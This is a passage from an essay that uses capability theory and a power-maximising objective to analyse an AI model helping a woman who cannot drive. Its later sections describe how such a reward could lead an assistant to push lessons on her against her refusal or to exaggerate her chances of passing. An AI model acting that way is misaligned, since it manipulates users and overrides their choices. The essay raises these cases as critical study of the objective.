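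The same thing can happen to Mara. Suppose the assistant starts with a 50% estimate that she would rather spend Saturdays at home than in the city, and assumes that she picks the option she prefers 88% of the time. If it wrongly assumes that she can drive, one Saturday at home raises the estimate to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If it correctly assumes that she can't get to the city, the estimate stays at 50%, because she would be at home whichever she preferred.

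Freedman and colleagues tested errors of this kind in simulated grids containing lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best route they had, and the robot inferred their preferences using a mistaken list of the routes open to them. The typical error did no damage, because the robot often chose an equally good route. But the losses could be very large when the robot's list included a best route that the person didn't have and left out routes that they did have. In the most extreme case, the person's choice looks like the worst one possible, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want.

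These were simplified worlds, but Mara could easily meet both conditions. Driving is an option only in the assistant's model, and she may have options the assistant has missed, such as help from a sister who visits every month.

Heitzig and Potham's assistant avoids this mistake because it doesn't guess at people's goals. Weighting each goal by how likely the person is to have it would bring the mistake back. Because the assistant counts Mara as a driver, it would then take her staying at home as evidence that the city hardly matters to her.

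### "She could have learned"

People reason this way about each other too. If Mara complains that she can't get to the city, a neighbour may answer that she could have learned to drive like everyone else. On this reasoning, not being able to drive was her choice, so nobody owes her anything for it.

One argument for this answer is that it is fitting to hold people responsible for the foreseeable consequences of their voluntary choices (Arneson 1989). On Arneson's account, an inequality between two people can be fair if their opportunities were equal at some point and the later difference came from voluntary choice or negligence. If Mara and her sister were both offered lessons at eighteen and only her sister took them, the difference between them today may be fair.

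A lot depends on the word "foreseeable". Suppose a bus ran every hour when Mara was eighteen, and the company withdrew it when she was forty. When she chose not to learn to drive, she wasn't choosing to be stuck in a village without a bus.

Even if Mara was careless at eighteen, it is strange to conclude that an assistant should do nothing for her now. Her having had the chance to learn to drive might count against compensating her for not being able to, but she can still learn, and that is a reason to teach her. If the assistant helped only people who were blameless, it would have to ask Mara how she spent her evenings thirty years ago. She would also be most likely to get help if she described herself as hopeless, which is a bad way to start learning.

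Many unlearned skills are options that people have turned down, and an assistant that treated every one of them as a lack would bother people constantly. Arneson goes further and doubts that every capability a person has matters. Being able to trek to the South Pole or eat at the most expensive restaurant in Omsk makes no difference to him, because he doesn't want to do either and expects he never will. He asks why we should value a capability that the person who has it, after careful and well-informed thought, doesn't value at all.

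Nussbaum would answer that options are freedoms, and that freedom is valuable in itself. She rejects the economists' habit of valuing a set of options by the best use someone could make of it. Both of them have a point in Mara's case. A road she never uses does her no harm, so the assistant can help keep it open without asking what she wants. But learning a skill she never uses would take twenty weeks of evenings, which is a lot to give up for an option she doesn't value.

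### Knowledge, cost and access

An assistant needs to distinguish people who have declined an option from people who really lack it. Arneson points out that people with equivalent options can still differ in whether they know about them, how well they can choose among them, and whether they have the strength of character to carry out their choice. Options also differ in what they demand. If Smith can get a good chance by crossing the street and Jones must trek across a desert for the same chance, their opportunities are unequal.

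These points suggest a test. An unlearned skill is a declined option if the person

- knows that she could learn it, how to begin and roughly what it would bring her,
- could learn it at a cost that is reasonable to expect of her, and
- has access to the lessons and is able to keep going with them.

The sacrifice needed to learn the skill is reasonable if the opportunity is still genuine in Wolff's sense. If any of the conditions isn't met, the assistant should treat the skill as something she may be missing, and can use the unmet condition to help decide what to offer.

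| Why Mara hasn't learned to drive | What is missing | What the assistant could offer |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks nobody can start at her age | Knowledge | The pass rate for people her age |
| Her father needs her every evening | A reasonable cost | Daytime lessons, or company for him |
| The only instructor has retired | Access | Lessons from the assistant |
| She panics behind the wheel | Access | Help with the panic first |
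| She took three lessons and prefers her garden | Nothing | Nothing, unless she asks |

Access has to include Mara's ability to persist, because panic can keep her out of a car just as distance can. For Arneson, better options can make up for a weaker ability to use them. So a learner who tends to give up might have as good an opportunity as a determined one if the instructor picks her up at home.

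The assistant should apply the test to her current situation. She may have sensibly turned down the lessons when the bus still ran, knowing all about them and able to afford them, but that doesn't show she would turn them down now that the bus has stopped running.

The test's conditions come in degrees, and the assistant often can't check them without talking to Mara. When it is unsure, it should ask, because she may spend years in the village if it wrongly assumes that she has decided against lessons, whereas an unnecessary question takes a minute of her time.

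### The claim not to be trained

Suppose Mara has all the knowledge, time and access she needs to learn a skill, but declines. An assistant rewarded for increasing her power could still gain by teaching her. Nussbaum's theory offers a reason for the assistant to stop.

Nussbaum argues that governments should promote capabilities and leave functionings to the people concerned. She sees a policy that promotes health as very different from one that promotes the capability to be healthy, because only the second respects people's choices about how to live. Citizens hold many religious and secular views of a good life, and a government that made everyone live in one approved way would fail to respect most of them. Some users of the approach disagree. Nussbaum reports that Arneson, for instance, has defended policies that push people into healthy habits. She and Sen value choice highly and so reject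 such policies.

Applied to skills, her argument supports making lessons available but opposes making Mara take them. An eager assistant could reply that driving is itself a capability. If the assistant somehow got Mara through the course, she would still be free not to drive, so it would have promoted a capability without imposing any functioning.

Taking lessons is also a functioning, and it would fill her evenings for twenty weeks. She already has the capability to take them or refuse them. An assistant that overrides her refusal takes away a choice she has now to give her another one later.

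Nussbaum does accept this exchange for children. She thinks requiring some functionings of them, as compulsory schooling does, is defensible because these are a necessary prelude to adult capability. An assistant can't justify imposing driving lessons on an adult in the same way, because almost any training is a prelude to capability, and if that were enough, adults would never be free of compulsory education. Children differ from adults because they are still developing the ability to plan a life. Nussbaum calls this ability practical reason and gives it a special place among her ten central capabilities. She writes that people who are well fed but have no say in planning their own nutrition are being cared for the way we care for infants.

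A homework assistant may therefore insist that a ten-year-old try a fractions problem before seeing the answer, at least if her parents or teachers agree, but an assistant helping a fifty-year-old with her tax return shouldn't insist that she do the arithmetic herself.

Nussbaum is writing about governments, which can fine and imprison people. A chatbot that answers an adult's question with a hint imposes much less, especially if one click turns the hints off. But when someone depends on an assistant, a nudge can come close to force. If Mara has no other way to get from the village to the city, an assistant that refuses to drive her until she has taken a lesson leaves her very little choice.

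Heitzig and Potham's formula has no term for consent. It can count a free evening as one of Mara's goals, but enough future options will outweigh it. They also describe using their measure as a limit on an assistant that otherwise does what its user asks. In one version, the assistant may act only if people's expected long-term power is at least as high as if today's level lasted for ever. Such an assistant has no reason to push lessons on Mara while her power is holding steady. It might still interfere in odd cases. If she wanted to stop after sixteen lessons, her measured power would probably fall, and the limit could prevent the assistant from cancelling the other four for her.

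### People who think they can't learn

Some refusals rest on a mistake. Suppose Mara says she doesn't care about driving, but she stopped caring years ago when she decided she could never learn. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, a want that has shrunk to fit what seems possible. The usual illustration is the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

Nussbaum doesn't base her theory on what people currently want, partly because their preferences may be distorted. But adapting isn't always a distortion. Mara's neighbour, whose eyesight rules out a licence, may also have stopped wanting to drive, but his preference fits the facts and he is probably happier for it. Mara wrongly thinks driving is out of her reach, unlike the fox, who really can't reach the grapes but is wrong to call them sour.

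Tengland says that self-confidence can be part of a capability, and that a complete lack of self-knowledge can undermine a capability by leading a person to choose badly. On this view, Mara's false belief is part of her lack of capability, and correcting it would add to what she can do.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take driving lessons. On some scale, she values being able to drive at 100 and the evenings she would give up for twenty weeks of lessons at 30. If she thinks she has a 5% chance of passing, the lessons are worth only 5 to her, and she sensibly refuses. At the true figure of 80%, they are worth 80, so she should take them. But if she loves spending her evenings in the garden and values them at 90, she should refuse even at 80%. The assistant can know the pass rate, but it can't easily know how much she values her evenings, so it should tell her the pass rate and leave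 the decision to her.

Heitzig and Potham's measure rewards an assistant for telling Mara the true pass rate. If their model of Mara includes her mistaken belief about the rate, she wouldn't book lessons even if she wanted to see the city, so her $C$ for the trip is 0 and her power is 2 bits. If she learns the true rate and believes it, her $C$ rises to 0.65 and her power to 2.15 bits. The assistant gets this reward even if she goes back to her garden instead of booking lessons, because $C$ depends on what she would do if she wanted to see the city.

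The reward also gives the assistant an incentive to exaggerate. If Mara's lessons cost 90, she would refuse them if she believed her chance of success was 80%, but accept them if she believed it was 95%. Heitzig and Potham warn that their assistant might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make their goals harder to reach. They suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe and the assistant's model of human behaviour. A similar penalty would have to cover what Mara believes about herself. Honest information will also discourage some people, such as a learner whose real chance of success is 10%.

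If she hears the figure and doesn't believe it, Arneson's account of rational preferences is useful. A person's first-best preferences are those she would have after calm, fully informed thought, if correcting her actual preferences had no drawbacks. Her second-best preferences also take into account how strongly she resists advice, the drawbacks of overcoming that resistance, and how likely anyone is to succeed. Arneson gives the example of choosing a birthday present for a man with a fixed taste for cheap thrills. Poetry might suit the person he would ideally be, but a bottle of jug wine will probably do him more good.

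Mara may most like to drive. If several honest conversations have left her as sure as ever that she can't, a lift may well be her second choice. Pressing her further would spoil her evenings and probably wouldn't change her mind. It would also let the assistant dismiss any refusal as an adaptive preference. The assistant would do better to give her the evidence once, offer a short try in an empty car park, and return to the subject only if she raises it or something changes, such as her bus route being cut.

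### How many options to offer

An assistant can also do harm by offering too much. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who makes one final choice among $k$ actions, each leading to a different goal. If $\beta$ is the person's rationality parameter, their chance of picking the action that leads to the goal they have is $e^\beta/(e^\beta+k-1)$, so their power is

$$I=\log_2 k+\zeta\log_2\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta+k-1}$$

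The first term grows as the menu gets longer, because more goals are within reach. The second falls, because the person is more likely to pick the wrong action. Their sum is highest at about

$$k^*\approx\frac{e^\beta-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With $\beta=2$ and $\zeta=2$, this gives 6.4, hence the earlier figure of about six options. With six options, the person picks correctly 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits. With two, they would pick correctly 88% of the time but have only 0.63 bits. With twenty, they would pick correctly 28% of the time and have 0.65 bits. Channel capacity does not account for mistakes, so an assistant maximising it would keep adding options.

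The best menu size of six depends on $\zeta$ as much as on the person. If $\zeta$ were 1.5, the best menu would have about thirteen options, and as $\zeta$ approaches 1 the limit on menu size disappears. The symmetry argument for setting $\zeta$ at 2 is unrelated to how many options people can handle.

The result that six options are best doesn't directly apply when an assistant offers Mara skills to learn, because her choice of a course isn't final. If she signs up for the cello by mistake, she can stop after two weeks and choose again. Suppose each wrong choice delays her by two weeks, with a discount factor of 0.99 a week, and all the courses take equally long. With $\beta$ and $\zeta$ still at 2, the best number of courses rises from six to about 370.

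The formula also makes every wrong option equally likely to be chosen. Someone who wants to learn to drive is unlikely to choose a napkin-folding course by mistake, but she might choose the worse of two driving schools. So ten very different skills may be easier to choose from than four similar courses.

However, the model doesn't include the effort of reading through the options, and nobody wants to consider 370 courses. This matters most when the assistant brings up courses unprompted, since each suggestion takes some of Mara's attention whether she wants it or not. The assistant could keep the full list for when she goes looking, and otherwise suggest only one or two skills that would change what she can do, such as driving.
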